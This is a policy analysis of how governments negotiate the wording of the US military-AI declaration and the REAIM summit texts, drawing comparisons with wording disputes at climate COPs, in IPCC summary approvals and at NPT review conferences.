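The General Assembly barred its scientific panel and Dialogue from discussing military AI, so governments have negotiated that subject elsewhere. In February 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague, where the United States also published its own declaration for other states to endorse. American diplomats then cut and softened their text, and 58 states had endorsed it by late 2024. The REAIM hosts wrote a more practical text at each summit, and support fell from about 60 states to 45.

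The trade-off between strong wording and many signatories explains this only in part, because the latest REAIM text has fewer supporters than the one before it and also drops the earlier text's sentence on nuclear weapons.

### What the United States took out

The American text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, is not binding and covers every military use of AI, from weapons to payroll. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists the twelve guidelines in the first version, of 16 February 2023. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, reproduce the November version, which has ten measures, and comment on each one. Steene, a Pentagon official, helped to develop the declaration.

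| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | "maintain human control and involvement" in decisions to use them | no mention |
| Human judgement | "appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment" | "appropriate care" |
| Lawful use | "effective steps" to ensure that militaries "only" use AI lawfully | "appropriate steps", without "only" |
| Senior oversight | "all" high-consequence uses | high-consequence uses |
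| Switching systems off | states "should design and engineer" this ability into their systems | one example of "appropriate safeguards" |
| Principles | "adopt, publish, and implement" | "adopt and implement" |
| Exports | a subject for further talks | no mention |
| Unintended bias | "deliberate steps" to minimise it | "proactive steps" to minimise it |
| Audits | "auditable methodologies" | "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel" |
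| Trusting the machine too much | no mention | training should reduce the risk |

The deleted nuclear sentence predated 2023. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, find the same wording in a working paper that France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted in 2022 to a conference reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The sentence required no change in US policy, because the 2022 US nuclear policy review already contained similar language.

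The resistance came from America's partners. According to Su and colleagues, consultations with allies persuaded Washington that the subject needed "much more discussion". Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, gives a more specific reason. Many signatories have no nuclear weapons, and they feared that agreeing to constrain such weapons would make them seem legitimate. But Bonnie Jenkins, the American under secretary responsible for arms control, told VOA, the US government's broadcaster, that countries should adopt the norm "even if they don't have nuclear weapons", because wider adoption would make it stronger.

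Governments that were uncomfortable with nuclear weapons ended up blocking a limit on how states use them. Their position makes some sense, because a rule requiring a human to make the decision to launch implies that a human is allowed to launch nuclear weapons.

Depp considers the other changes either improvements or "exceedingly minor", and some of them are. The drafters probably replaced "deliberate steps" with "proactive steps" to swap American wording for language that the NATO allies had already accepted. Steene and Jenks point out that the first phrase is the Pentagon's own and that the second appears in NATO's principles. Depp instead reads "proactive" as a sign that states should fix bias before it appears.

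Depp understates how much other edits matter. In February, states were to build systems that people could disengage or deactivate, but by November this was only one example of a safeguard that a state might choose. The reference to "appropriate levels of human judgment" also disappeared, although under both versions trained personnel should make "context-informed judgments". The wording on audits is stronger in one respect, because methods must now be transparent as well as auditable, but Steene and Jenks stress that nobody outside a state's own defence establishment can inspect them.

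The November drafters kept the promise to continue discussing these practices in a list of commitments at the end and dropped only the part about exports, although Depp also thinks they abandoned the promise.

Some qualifiers have ordinary technical reasons. Steene and Jenks explain that "unintended" is needed before "bias" because armed forces sometimes want a bias, for example when they decide to promote more air defence officers. "Minimize" is used because nobody can eliminate bias completely.

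### From one state to 58, and then silence

The two versions of the US declaration are a poor test of whether weaker wording attracts signatories, because other governments had probably been waiting for the final version rather than refusing the stronger one. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law, reports that no other state had publicly endorsed the February text by late October 2023. On 1 November, Vice President Harris announced that 32 states supported the new one. But Su and colleagues describe the February text as preliminary and say that Washington opened the declaration for endorsement only in November.

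Support then grew quickly. Wang reported in the South China Morning Post that 45 countries had joined by mid-November. The law firm Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) put the number at 54 in March 2024, and Su and colleagues found 58 on the State Department's list that November. China stayed out, and analysts told Wang that it was more interested in discussion than in limiting its military options. As of March 2024, India, Israel, Pakistan and Norway, a NATO ally, had not joined either.

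At a meeting hosted by the State Department that month, 161 participants from 60 countries planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. Little seems to have happened since the change of administration in 2025. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* (February 2026), Horowitz and Kahn describe the United States as stepping back from leadership on military AI. They suggest that the REAIM summits take over some of the training and support work "previously done" under the declaration. That phrase implies that the work has stopped, but it doesn't show that Washington has formally abandoned the declaration.

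### Three REAIM texts

The REAIM summits have had different hosts, and each has produced one text.

| Summit | Text | Countries present | States endorsing | United States | China | Human control over nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | more than 80 | 57 to just over 60 | yes | yes | no mention |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 96 | 61 | yes | no | yes |
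| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 85 | 35, later 45 | no | no | no mention |

Sources differ on how many governments endorsed the text at The Hague. The American Journal of International Law note counts 57, while the Dutch foreign minister, Hoekstra (2023), one of the hosts, put the number above 60 in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*. The hosts had not invited Russia, and Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa did not endorse the text.

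The soft wording of the REAIM (2023) text helps explain why both Washington and Beijing could accept it. Nearly half of its 25 points begin with "we recognise", "we stress" or "we invite". Its clearest promise is that signatories "will work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable" for decisions made with military AI. It also invites states to write national strategies. One point warns that armed forces that are slow to adopt AI may fall behind, and that hasty adoption can cause harm. Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence* called the text "modest" and reported complaints that it ignored AI-guided drones. China said at the time that it would rather work through the UN.

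The Blueprint that REAIM (2024) produced in Seoul was firmer. It says that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines" and calls for measures on "human judgement and control over the use of force". It also restores, in the same words, the nuclear sentence that the Americans had dropped ten months earlier, and adds "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons".

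That addition addresses the objection Depp described. A government can accept a limit on nuclear weapons and state in the same sentence that it wants to get rid of them. Sixty-one of the 96 countries present endorsed the text, according to *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024). Four of them have nuclear weapons: France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Pakistan had not joined the American declaration, so the two groups of signatories differ, and this doesn't prove that the same clause would have saved the sentence in 2023. It does show that a sentence one group of states rejects can sometimes stay in a declaration if a few words are added.

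According to Lee's Reuters report, *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*, China was one of roughly 30 governments that sent a representative to Seoul but did not endorse the Blueprint. Lee gives no explanation from China. The nuclear principle was probably not the obstacle, because two months later Xi Jinping and Joe Biden jointly stressed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". But Beijing may have objected to the Seoul sentence's broader wording, which covers all actions "critical to informing and executing" such decisions. That could include early warning and intelligence analysis, where armed forces have good reasons to want AI. Beijing may also have disliked the Blueprint's call for controls to stop "irresponsible actors" from acquiring harmful military AI, which governments could cite to justify export restrictions.

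A researcher at UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, called the Blueprint an "incremental step forward" and warned Lee that many countries might not want to engage if the process went "too fast, too soon".

### More practical, and weaker on nuclear weapons

The A Coruña text from REAIM (2026) has 28 paragraphs and is mostly a list of things for defence ministries to do. They should keep audit trails, report incidents, review the legality of AI-enabled weapons, train operators before a system enters service, and name a responsible official, such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer". They should also consider ways to communicate in a crisis. The drafters went further than either earlier text by warning that AI could advance faster than the methods for testing it, and by mentioning artificial general intelligence and "even Artificial Superintelligence".

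The declaration's form is softer than its content. It does not use the word "commit", and everything in its list follows the phrase "we invite all stakeholders, as applicable". States should share information about their policies "where consistent with national security". The declaration also drops Seoul's phrase about human control over the use of force. Instead, AI systems that help commanders decide "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", and the degree of human involvement should be "appropriate" to the circumstances.

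The A Coruña text also omits the nuclear sentence. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, finds this unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they use their arsenals. The commentary compares the text with the report of the Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body that the Government of the Netherlands (2023) announced at the first summit. The commission had asked for a legally binding agreement on human control over nuclear use, which nuclear-armed states would plausibly refuse. But France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom accepted the non-binding sentence in Seoul and also endorsed the A Coruña text, so their reluctance is a poor explanation for why the sentence was dropped. The drafters may have thought it unnecessary, since they presented the new text as "building on" the Blueprint,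 or they may have hoped that omitting it would attract more states.

If so, it didn't work.

### Why so few states signed in A Coruña

Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reported for Reuters that 35 of the 85 countries present had endorsed the A Coruña Declaration on the last day. RSIS counted 40 three weeks later. The official list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now has 45 names, still without the United States or China. It is the first REAIM text that neither country supports, though Waldersee's report wrongly says that China also stayed out of the 2023 text.

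The best-known explanation came from the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, who told Waldersee that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible limits but don't want to limit themselves while their adversaries carry on. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by refusing to hold back, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had held back. This is a reasonable account of the arms race, but it explains why governments write weak texts better than why they then refuse to sign them. A non-binding text full of exceptions barely constrains an army, and the Netherlands itself signed.

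Several delegates and attendees, whom Waldersee does not name, instead said that tension between the United States and its European allies, and doubt about how relations would develop, had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Horowitz and Kahn say much the same, and report that the American and Chinese delegations were substantially smaller than in Seoul. RSIS mentions the fear in early 2026 that the United States might annex Greenland.

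The list of endorsing states gives this explanation some support. Five of the 27 EU members are missing: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia. The first four border Russia and depend heavily on American protection, so they had the most reason not to sign a text that Washington was avoiding. This evidence is only suggestive, because Finland and Norway also border Russia and both signed.

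Waldersee also quotes Yasmin Afina of UNIDIR, which advised the hosts. She said some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, as her colleague had predicted in Seoul. This probably explains some of the refusals, but it can't explain them all. Fifty-eight states had already endorsed legal reviews, rigorous testing, documentation and operator training in the American declaration. The newer items in A Coruña, such as a named official and incident reporting, are hardly more demanding. The biggest change by 2026 was that the United States no longer backed such texts on military AI, though it endorsed the New Delhi declaration on civilian AI later the same month.

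Timing and luck may also have played a small part. The hosts had planned the summit for the second half of 2025, and RSIS thinks the delay reduced momentum. *Artificial Intelligence in the Service of Peace* (2026), published in the Spanish defence ministry's magazine *Revista Española de Defensa*, reports that bad weather kept Spain's foreign minister from attending, which is unlikely to have helped last-minute persuasion.

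RSIS argues that after three texts, a fourth summit may need to move away from outcome documents and work on putting safeguards into practice. Outsiders would then lose what RSIS itself calls a "barometer" of support for limits on military AI. Horowitz and Kahn would rather have middle powers keep the process going, invite Washington and Beijing every time, and not worry much about whether they take part. The A Coruña text includes a call for "upcoming REAIM hosts" to continue the work, but no next host was named at the summit.

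### Votes in the General Assembly

Some observers think states have simply moved to the UN. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored two General Assembly resolutions on military AI, 79/239 in December 2024 and 80/58 in 2025. The first concerns dialogue and compliance with international law. In the second, the Assembly called for three days of informal talks in Geneva, scheduled for June 2026.

RSIS calls the idea of a rival platform misleading, because the REAIM founders sponsored both resolutions and meant them to bring the summits' ideas to more states. Whatever the sponsors intended, other governments could still decide that one forum is enough, and China had preferred the UN from the start. UNIDIR (2026) described REAIM as "at an inflection point" now that the UN's processes are growing. The Spanish hosts asked that the summit's conclusions feed into UN debates.

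The sponsors of a UN General Assembly resolution need only a majority of votes, so unlike the host of a declaration, they can keep a passage that some states reject and let those states vote against it. Resolutions can attract far more support than summit declarations. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports more than twice as many supporters as any REAIM text has had.

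The same method produced a different result on nuclear weapons. In 2025 the Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. Every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained, according to RSIS. Four of them had endorsed the Seoul sentence on human control a year earlier. One difference is that the Seoul sentence repeated what France, the United Kingdom and the United States had already said about their own arsenals.

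## What do climate texts show about bargaining over single words?

Unlike the sponsors of a General Assembly resolution, climate negotiators can't outvote a state that objects to a sentence. The nearly 200 governments in the UN climate convention meet every year at a Conference of the Parties (COP), but in three decades they have never agreed on how to vote. The passage on voting in their draft rules is still in square brackets, so they decide by consensus.

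This makes the talks slow but unusually easy to study. The host, called the presidency, often publishes successive drafts during the summit, and reporters compare them within hours. Much of the argument is over a single verb or noun.

| Summit | Wording in a draft | Adopted wording | Who wanted the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, 2015 | rich countries "shall continue taking the lead" on emission targets | "should continue taking the lead" | United States |
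| Glasgow, 2021 | "phase-out of unabated coal power" | "phasedown of unabated coal power" | India, with Chinese support |
| Dubai, 2023 | "phase out of fossil fuels" | "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems" | Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters |
| Belém, 2025 | roadmaps "to progressively overcome their dependency on fossil fuels" | no roadmap, and no mention of fossil fuels | Arab states, Russia and others |
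| Antalya, 2026 | "accelerated action to phase out fossil fuels" | no overall text | Saudi-led oil exporters and Russia |

### "Shall" and "should" in Paris

On 12 December 2015, the French presidency released what it intended as the final text of the Paris Agreement. Article 4.4 said that developed countries "shall" continue taking the lead by adopting economy-wide emission targets, while developing countries "should" continue to strengthen their efforts. American lawyers noticed the "shall" within hours. In a treaty, "shall" normally creates a legal duty, and a new legal duty to cut emissions would probably have needed the consent of the US Senate, which the Republican majority was certain to refuse.

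Secretary of State John Kerry told the French that the United States could not join with "shall" in the text. The Americans said that earlier drafts had used "should" and that "shall" was a mistake. The presidency could have reopened the article, but then other governments would have wanted their own changes. Instead, after a long delay, a senior official of the convention's secretariat read out a list of small technical corrections to the full meeting, including the change of verb. Foreign minister Laurent Fabius brought down the gavel soon afterwards. Nicaragua's delegate had wanted to speak before the decision but was only allowed to speak after it.

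Because both halves of Article 4.4 now use "should", the correction also removed a legal distinction between rich and poor countries that developing countries had defended for years. They accepted this because the alternative was an agreement without the United States, the world's second-largest emitter.

Elsewhere in Article 4, negotiators kept "shall" but carefully limited what it requires. Each country "shall prepare, communicate and maintain" its climate targets, but it is not obliged to meet them.

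### Coal in Glasgow

At the Glasgow climate summit in November 2021, the British presidency's first draft called on governments to speed up "the phasing-out of coal and subsidies for fossil fuels". Two days later, the second draft narrowed this to "unabated coal power" and "inefficient" subsidies. A third draft called only for "efforts towards" a phase-out. Pardikar (2026), in *Counterpoint*, a commentary for the climate news site Drilled, points out that the word "unabated" allows a coal plant to keep running if its owner attaches carbon capture equipment. The final decision doesn't define "unabated".

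The promise had already been weakened twice when India's environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, took the floor at the closing session and read out a replacement, "phasedown". He added that support for the poor would be "in line with national circumstances". China had also asked for softer coal language. Its negotiators could take the wording from a joint declaration with the United States three days earlier, which said that China would "phase down" its coal consumption. Because the United States had signed that declaration, it could hardly call the verb unacceptable.

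Switzerland, Mexico and several island states complained about the change and how it was made, but none of them blocked the decision. Alok Sharma, the British president of the talks, apologised to the delegates and came close to tears. India's leverage came largely from timing, because an objection on the last evening threatened everything else in the package, including money and rules that the complaining governments had spent two weeks (or in some cases six years) negotiating.

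The Glasgow pact was still the first COP decision to name coal. A year later, in Sharm el-Sheikh, India itself proposed extending "phase down" from coal to all fossil fuels, which would have moved some of the pressure onto oil and gas producers. About 80 countries backed the idea, but the Egyptian presidency never put it in a draft.

### Fossil fuels in Dubai

At the 2023 climate talks in Dubai, a draft of 8 December offered four versions of a fossil fuel phase-out and a fifth option, "no text". Two days earlier, Haitham Al Ghais, secretary-general of the oil exporters' group OPEC, had written to members urging them to reject "any text or formula that targets energy" instead of emissions. The distinction helps exporters because carbon capture can count towards a promise to cut emissions but not a promise to cut fuels.

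On 11 December, the presidency dropped "phase out". Its new draft listed actions that governments "could" take, among them "reducing both consumption and production of fossil fuels". The EU, the United States and the island states protested, mostly about "could", which made every action on the list optional. The final decision of 13 December calls on governments "to contribute to" a list of global efforts, including "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems".

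Each side got something. The exporters avoided "phase out", limited the sentence to energy systems (which leaves out plastics, for example) and kept the phrase "in a nationally determined manner". The other side got the words "fossil fuels" into a COP decision for the first time and removed "could". Pardikar notes that the same decision also accepts a role for carbon capture and for transitional fuels, usually taken to mean gas.

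The presidency negotiated this wording in private with groups of countries, not in response to an objection from the floor, and adopted it within minutes of opening the final session. Samoa's delegate, speaking for the small island states, then said that they had not been in the room when it was adopted.

### The roadmap that left the text in Belém

"Transitioning away" has no date, so the countries that wanted more asked for a plan. A draft of the main decision at Belém, published on 18 November 2025, contained options for helping countries write roadmaps away from fossil fuels, and an option to leave the subject out. More than 80 countries supported a roadmap, while Arab states, Russia and a number of large developing countries opposed it. By the morning of 21 November, the Brazilian presidency had removed the roadmap from the text. About two dozen governments then wrote that they could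 not support an outcome without one.

Parties at COP30 reached a compromise after nearly 24 hours of continuous closed-door talks, according to C2ES, an American climate policy institute. The adopted decision launched an "Accelerator" that Third World Network, an advocacy group based in Malaysia, quotes as "cooperative, facilitative and voluntary". The decision mentions the "United Arab Emirates Consensus", the official name of the Dubai outcome, but does not say what was in it. Brazil announced that it would write roadmaps on fossil fuels and deforestation on its own authority and report on them a year later, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025). *COP30* (2025), by the specialist climate publication Carbon Brief, listed a "voluntary plan to curb fossil fuels" among the results.

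The Bulletin's analysts, quoted in IISD's *Challenging COP 30 talks elude consensus on fossil fuels, deforestation*, attributed the deadlock to an emphasis on national sovereignty and "domestic red lines". The American delegation was absent for the first time since 1992, so this removal could not be blamed on the United States.

### Antalya: the other side uses its veto

The phrase came back in November 2026 in Antalya, where Türkiye hosted the summit and Australia's climate minister, Chris Bowen, ran the negotiations. Carbon Brief's *COP31 cover decision ‘reflections’ text* (2026) describes an organised summary, published on 13 November, of everything delegations wanted in the final political text. Three days later, the presidency turned it into a draft of 144 paragraphs, with a note that the text was "not intended to reflect consensus", according to Carbon Brief's *First draft cover decision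 lands at COP31* (2026). The draft repeated the Dubai wording and also called for a phase-out of fossil fuels. It included proposals that had no chance of being adopted, such as new binding targets for rich countries under the old Kyoto Protocol. The Straits Times' *COP31 draft deal calls for ‘accelerated action’ to exit fossil fuels* (2026) reported that Bowen described the draft as something to whittle down. Its strong wording is therefore poor evidence of what the presidency thought it could get.

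The second draft, on 19 November, had 80 paragraphs, and Carbon Brief's *Second draft ‘cover decision’ at COP31* (2026) compared it with the first:

- Every mention of fossil fuels had gone, and so had the reference to the paragraph of the Dubai decision that names them.
- A new list of areas for cooperation copied the structure of that Dubai paragraph but introduced it with "through, inter alia", so governments could choose among the items. This was much the same device as the "could" that negotiators had thrown out in Dubai.
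- On trade measures such as the EU's carbon border levy, "expresses serious concerns" had become "notes the concerns", a long way down the ladder of diplomatic verbs.
- A target of $120 billion a year for helping poor countries adapt to climate change had disappeared.

The presidency made one more concession in UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft timed at 2 a.m. on 22 November, which opens by recalling the "United Arab Emirates Consensus in its entirety". A similarly veiled mention had been enough for the EU in Belém, but this time the EU, the United Kingdom, Panama, the Marshall Islands, Vanuatu and others refused the "Antalya Pact" in the closing session. Bowen blamed "unbridgeable red lines", according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express, *Climate deal collapses in chaotic end to COP31* (2026).

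Carbon capture helps to explain why the EU refused a formula that it had accepted a year earlier. *COP31 ends with no major deal* (Das, 2026) reports that the proposed pact included an ambition to expand the technology to gigatonne scale by 2035. Mohammad Ayoub, the Saudi negotiator speaking for the Arab Group, defended this by saying that climate change "requires all solutions on the table". The European Parliament's research service says in *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) that the EU rejected the text because it combined no mention of fossil fuels with plenty of carbon capture. Belém's decision had only left fossil fuels unmentioned, whereas this one would have endorsed a way to keep burning them.

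### Who broke the consensus?

Accounts disagree about who was responsible for the collapse of the Antalya pact and how many countries backed the EU. The European Parliament's researchers write that more than 130 countries refused to adopt the pact after a small group had blocked any language on fossil fuels. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), written for Third World Network, blames the EU and disputes that 130 countries backed its demand. Its account of the private meetings relies on unnamed sources, and Third World Network usually sides with developing countries against the EU.

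Still, the figure of 130 refusals is hard to believe. Pardikar reports that Ghana, for the African Group, and India, for a bloc of like-minded developing countries, said in the closing session that they would accept the pact despite its faults. The African Group alone has 54 members. allAfrica's *COP31 Cover Deal Collapses As EU and Others Reject Draft* (2026) reports, more plausibly, that a coalition of more than 130 countries pushed to reaffirm the Dubai wording. A government can want a phrase and still accept a text without it, as most of the roadmap's supporters had done in Belém.

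Oil exporters and the EU both used a veto, but only the EU had to do so in public. Oil exporters got the words removed from the draft during consultations, so by the last day they had nothing to object to. The EU then had to reject a finished text and came to be seen as the party that "collapsed" the talks. Anyone reading only the closing speeches would misjudge who had shaped the text. No text could pass by consensus because one side rejected strong wording and the other rejected weak wording.

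Some people thought that no pact was the better result. Euronews raised the question in its headline, *COP31 failed, but did negotiators prevent an even worse outcome?* (2026), and a fossil fuel researcher quoted by allAfrica said that failure at least kept "false solutions" from being validated. This view has a sound basis, because adopted wording becomes agreed language. A pact that promoted carbon capture and left out fossil fuels would have been the starting point for the next negotiation. But without a pact, the electrification target and everything else in the text were also lost.

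The damage was limited because the pact was a cover decision, a broad political statement that the presidency adds to the formal agenda. Pardikar traces the practice to Glasgow and argues that these texts are hasty, carry less weight than negotiated agenda items and are not monitored. She counts the Dubai outcome among them, although negotiators produced its fossil fuel paragraph under an agenda item, the first review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Governments in Antalya still adopted decisions on climate finance, adaptation and help for workers in declining industries, though Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) describes most of them as weak or procedural.

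### Does the wording only get stronger?

In Glasgow, governments accepted a weak phrase about coal, and two years later in Dubai they built on it to agree on a broader phrase about all fossil fuels. People who defend weak declarations often have this process in mind, and Russell's remark about building on the New Delhi commitments is an example.

Governments have since retreated from the Dubai wording on fossil fuels. On the last scheduled day in Antalya, Anderson (2026) wrote in *COP31 Draft Deal Drops Fossil Fuels References*, for Health Policy Watch, that the summit was set to be the second in a row whose main decision did not name fossil fuels. The Dubai paragraph still stands and is the strongest statement all these governments have made on the subject, but a phrase they can't repeat is losing some of its force as agreed language. Exporters had more reason to resist "transitioning away"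 once they had seen what campaigners and courts could do with it than when it was new.

### Governments edit the science too

Climate negotiators argue from a common set of findings that governments have approved. Every five to seven years, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews published research in reports of a thousand pages or more. Scientists write the reports, and governments accept the chapters as a whole but approve the short summary for policymakers line by line.

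The scientists first send a draft to governments for written comments, then revise it. Delegates meet for about a week with the text on a screen. They discuss each sentence until nobody objects, and move the difficult ones to smaller groups. The scientists attend and can refuse any wording that the underlying chapters do not support. A government can therefore get a true sentence removed or qualified, but it can't easily add a false one.

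In *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) compared versions of the summaries before and after government review and approval. The summaries generally got longer, by 17% to 53% in recent assessments, but only some became easier to read. The researchers followed one summary through every stage and found that most changes came before the approval meeting, when the scientists were responding to written comments. Those edits mainly improved clarity and rigour. At the meeting, delegates pushed more for policy relevance, extra examples and finer distinctions in expert judgement.

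The exceptions were politically sensitive passages that got shorter because governments could not agree on them. The best-known case is the 2014 summary on cutting emissions, approved in Berlin. Governments removed figures that grouped countries by income, which would have drawn attention to the rapid growth of emissions in countries such as China. Robert Stavins, an economist who co-led the chapter on international cooperation, wrote afterwards that delegates had deleted almost 75% of his section of the summary. The figures stayed in the longer technical summary, which governments don't approve line by line.

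Some of the researchers who measured the process had also helped run it, so they may have been inclined to judge it favorably. But the lengths are easy to check, and one would expect growth when 100 or more delegations can each ask for an example. Word counts can't show whether a short deletion mattered more than a long addition, and Berlin suggests it sometimes does.

Governments also argue over a report after approving it. In October 2018, they approved the IPCC's summary on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at the COP in Katowice, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report and wanted to "note" it instead. Negotiators settled on welcoming its "timely completion" rather than the report itself. In June 2026, many countries at preparatory talks criticised "coordinated attacks" on science, according to Carbon Brief's *Bonn climate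 talks* (2026).

### What carries over to AI

The same veto exists wherever governments work by consensus, as they do in the G7, in BRICS and, in practice, on most UN texts about AI. A chair can sometimes overrule an objection, though none would try this with the EU, Saudi Arabia or the United States. In Cancún in 2010, the Mexican president of the talks adopted a package over Bolivia's objection, saying that consensus did not mean unanimity.

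AI summits avoid the veto by keeping open lists of supporters, and climate presidencies do much the same when consensus fails. Around 80 countries signed the electrification target in Antalya as a separate pledge, and Brazil's roadmaps are a one-country version of the method. Chatterjee and Kung's sources describe a negotiator telling the presidency that it could issue its own declaration as long as the formal decision contained only what everyone had accepted. An AI summit declaration is more or less equivalent to a presidency's own declaration, so its wording is better compared with a climate pledge than with a COP decision.

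States also use wording to defend what they sell. OPEC's preference for "emissions" over "energy" moves attention from the product to its side effects. A government protecting its AI companies can similarly talk about harmful uses and avoid the models themselves. But at Glasgow, India was defending coal, a fuel it burns rather than exports, and governments that hope to grow using other countries' AI systems may resist strict wording for the same reason.

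The ratchet is harder to transfer to AI summits. Both COPs and AI summits change hosts every year, but the climate talks have a treaty, a permanent secretariat and numbered decisions. When the Antalya draft left out "paragraph 28 of decision 1/CMA.5", everyone could name exactly what was missing. Under the draft rules, unfinished items also go automatically onto the next agenda, as three did after Antalya. The AI summits have none of this, so the Indian hosts in 2026 could leave out the Seoul ministers' promise on risk thresholds without anyone having to vote, object or explain. The UN's Global Dialogue comes closer, because unfinished business from its first meeting passes to the second, but nothing yet guarantees a third.

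Governments negotiating on AI also lack findings that they have all approved. Climate negotiators can fight over whether to "welcome" a number, but they have a number to discuss, and a temperature record is much easier to agree on than the chance that people will lose control of an AI system. The UN's AI panel doesn't need governments to approve its sentences, so it is faster than the IPCC and avoids a week of negotiations like the one in Berlin. But because no government has accepted the panel's findings line by line, any of them can treat the report as the opinion of 40 experts.

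## What do arms-control texts show about agreement by consensus?

Governments mostly chose consensus in arms control, whereas climate negotiators ended up with it because they never agreed on how to vote. Governments are especially unwilling to let others outvote them on their own weapons, and limits on missiles or armed drones do little good if the states that own them stay out.

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where any of 65 members can block a decision, last negotiated a treaty in 1996. What happened to that treaty, a ban on nuclear test explosions, helps explain why diplomats put up with the consensus rule. India refused to let the conference adopt the text, so Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, which approved it by 158 votes to 3. The vote did not win India's agreement. Thirty years later the ban is still not in force, because 44 named states must ratify it first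 and India is one of those that haven't.

### The "unequivocal undertaking" of 2000

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, five states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) may have nuclear weapons, and all other parties renounce them. In return, Article VI commits every party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament. The parties meet roughly every five years to review the treaty and try to agree on a final document. Their rules allow a two-thirds vote if every attempt at consensus fails, but no conference has adopted a final document that way.

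At the 2000 conference, the nuclear powers accepted an "unequivocal undertaking" to "accomplish the total elimination of their nuclear arsenals". Seven countries calling themselves the New Agenda Coalition (Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa and Sweden) had pushed for the phrase. It goes well beyond Article VI because it commits the nuclear powers to a result, not just to negotiations. But the coalition had asked for "speedy and total elimination" in earlier General Assembly resolutions, and the 2000 text has neither "speedy" nor a date, so a government can keep affirming the promise indefinitely without fulfilling it.

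The undertaking was one of thirteen steps agreed in 2000, some of which were much more specific. One called for preserving the treaty that limited American and Russian missile defences, but the United States withdrew from it two years later. The 2005 review conference ended without a substantive document, partly because the Bush administration did not want to treat the 2000 promises as still current. In 2010, under Obama, all parties reaffirmed the undertaking in almost the same words.

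No review conference since 2010 has adopted a final document, so the 2010 wording is still the latest that every party has accepted. Governments that want disarmament can still quote it, and the nuclear powers have not been able to negotiate weaker wording to replace it. Under a consensus rule, a failed conference at least leaves earlier agreements in place.

### Three failures in a row

Disputes over particular regions ended each of the last three conferences.

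| Conference | Disputed passage | Who objected |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | The UN secretary-general would convene a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction by 1 March 2016 | United States, United Kingdom, Canada |
| 2022 | "Grave concern" about military activity at Ukrainian nuclear plants, including Zaporizhzhia, and Ukraine's loss of control over them | Russia |
| 2026 | "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons" | Iran, while the United States insisted on keeping it |

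In 2015, the objectors' main complaint was that the deadline would apply whether or not the states of the region had agreed on an agenda. Israel had the most at stake, but it has never joined the treaty and so had no vote or veto of its own. In 2022, the drafters tried to make the passage acceptable to Russia by not saying who had taken the plants from Ukraine, but Russia rejected it even though everyone knew who had. Many non-nuclear states were unhappy with how little the same draft said about disarmament, but because Russia objected, none of them had to decide whether to block it.

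The 2026 conference ended on 22 May. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), anonymous diplomats said the American delegation would not give up the sentence about Iran, in paragraph 15 of an eight-page draft. Iran rejected it and also objected that the drafters had removed an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. No wording could satisfy both sides, as with fossil fuels in Antalya.

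Iran already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons when it joined the treaty, but "never" goes further because the treaty lets any party withdraw on three months' notice. The sentence would also have singled out Iran in a document that did not mention the attacks on the country.

The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the draft to the meeting. "No one [state] blocked consensus", he told reporters, explaining that he had seen there was none and wanted to stay neutral. As a result, no state formally objected, and accounts of which states refused what come largely from anonymous diplomats.

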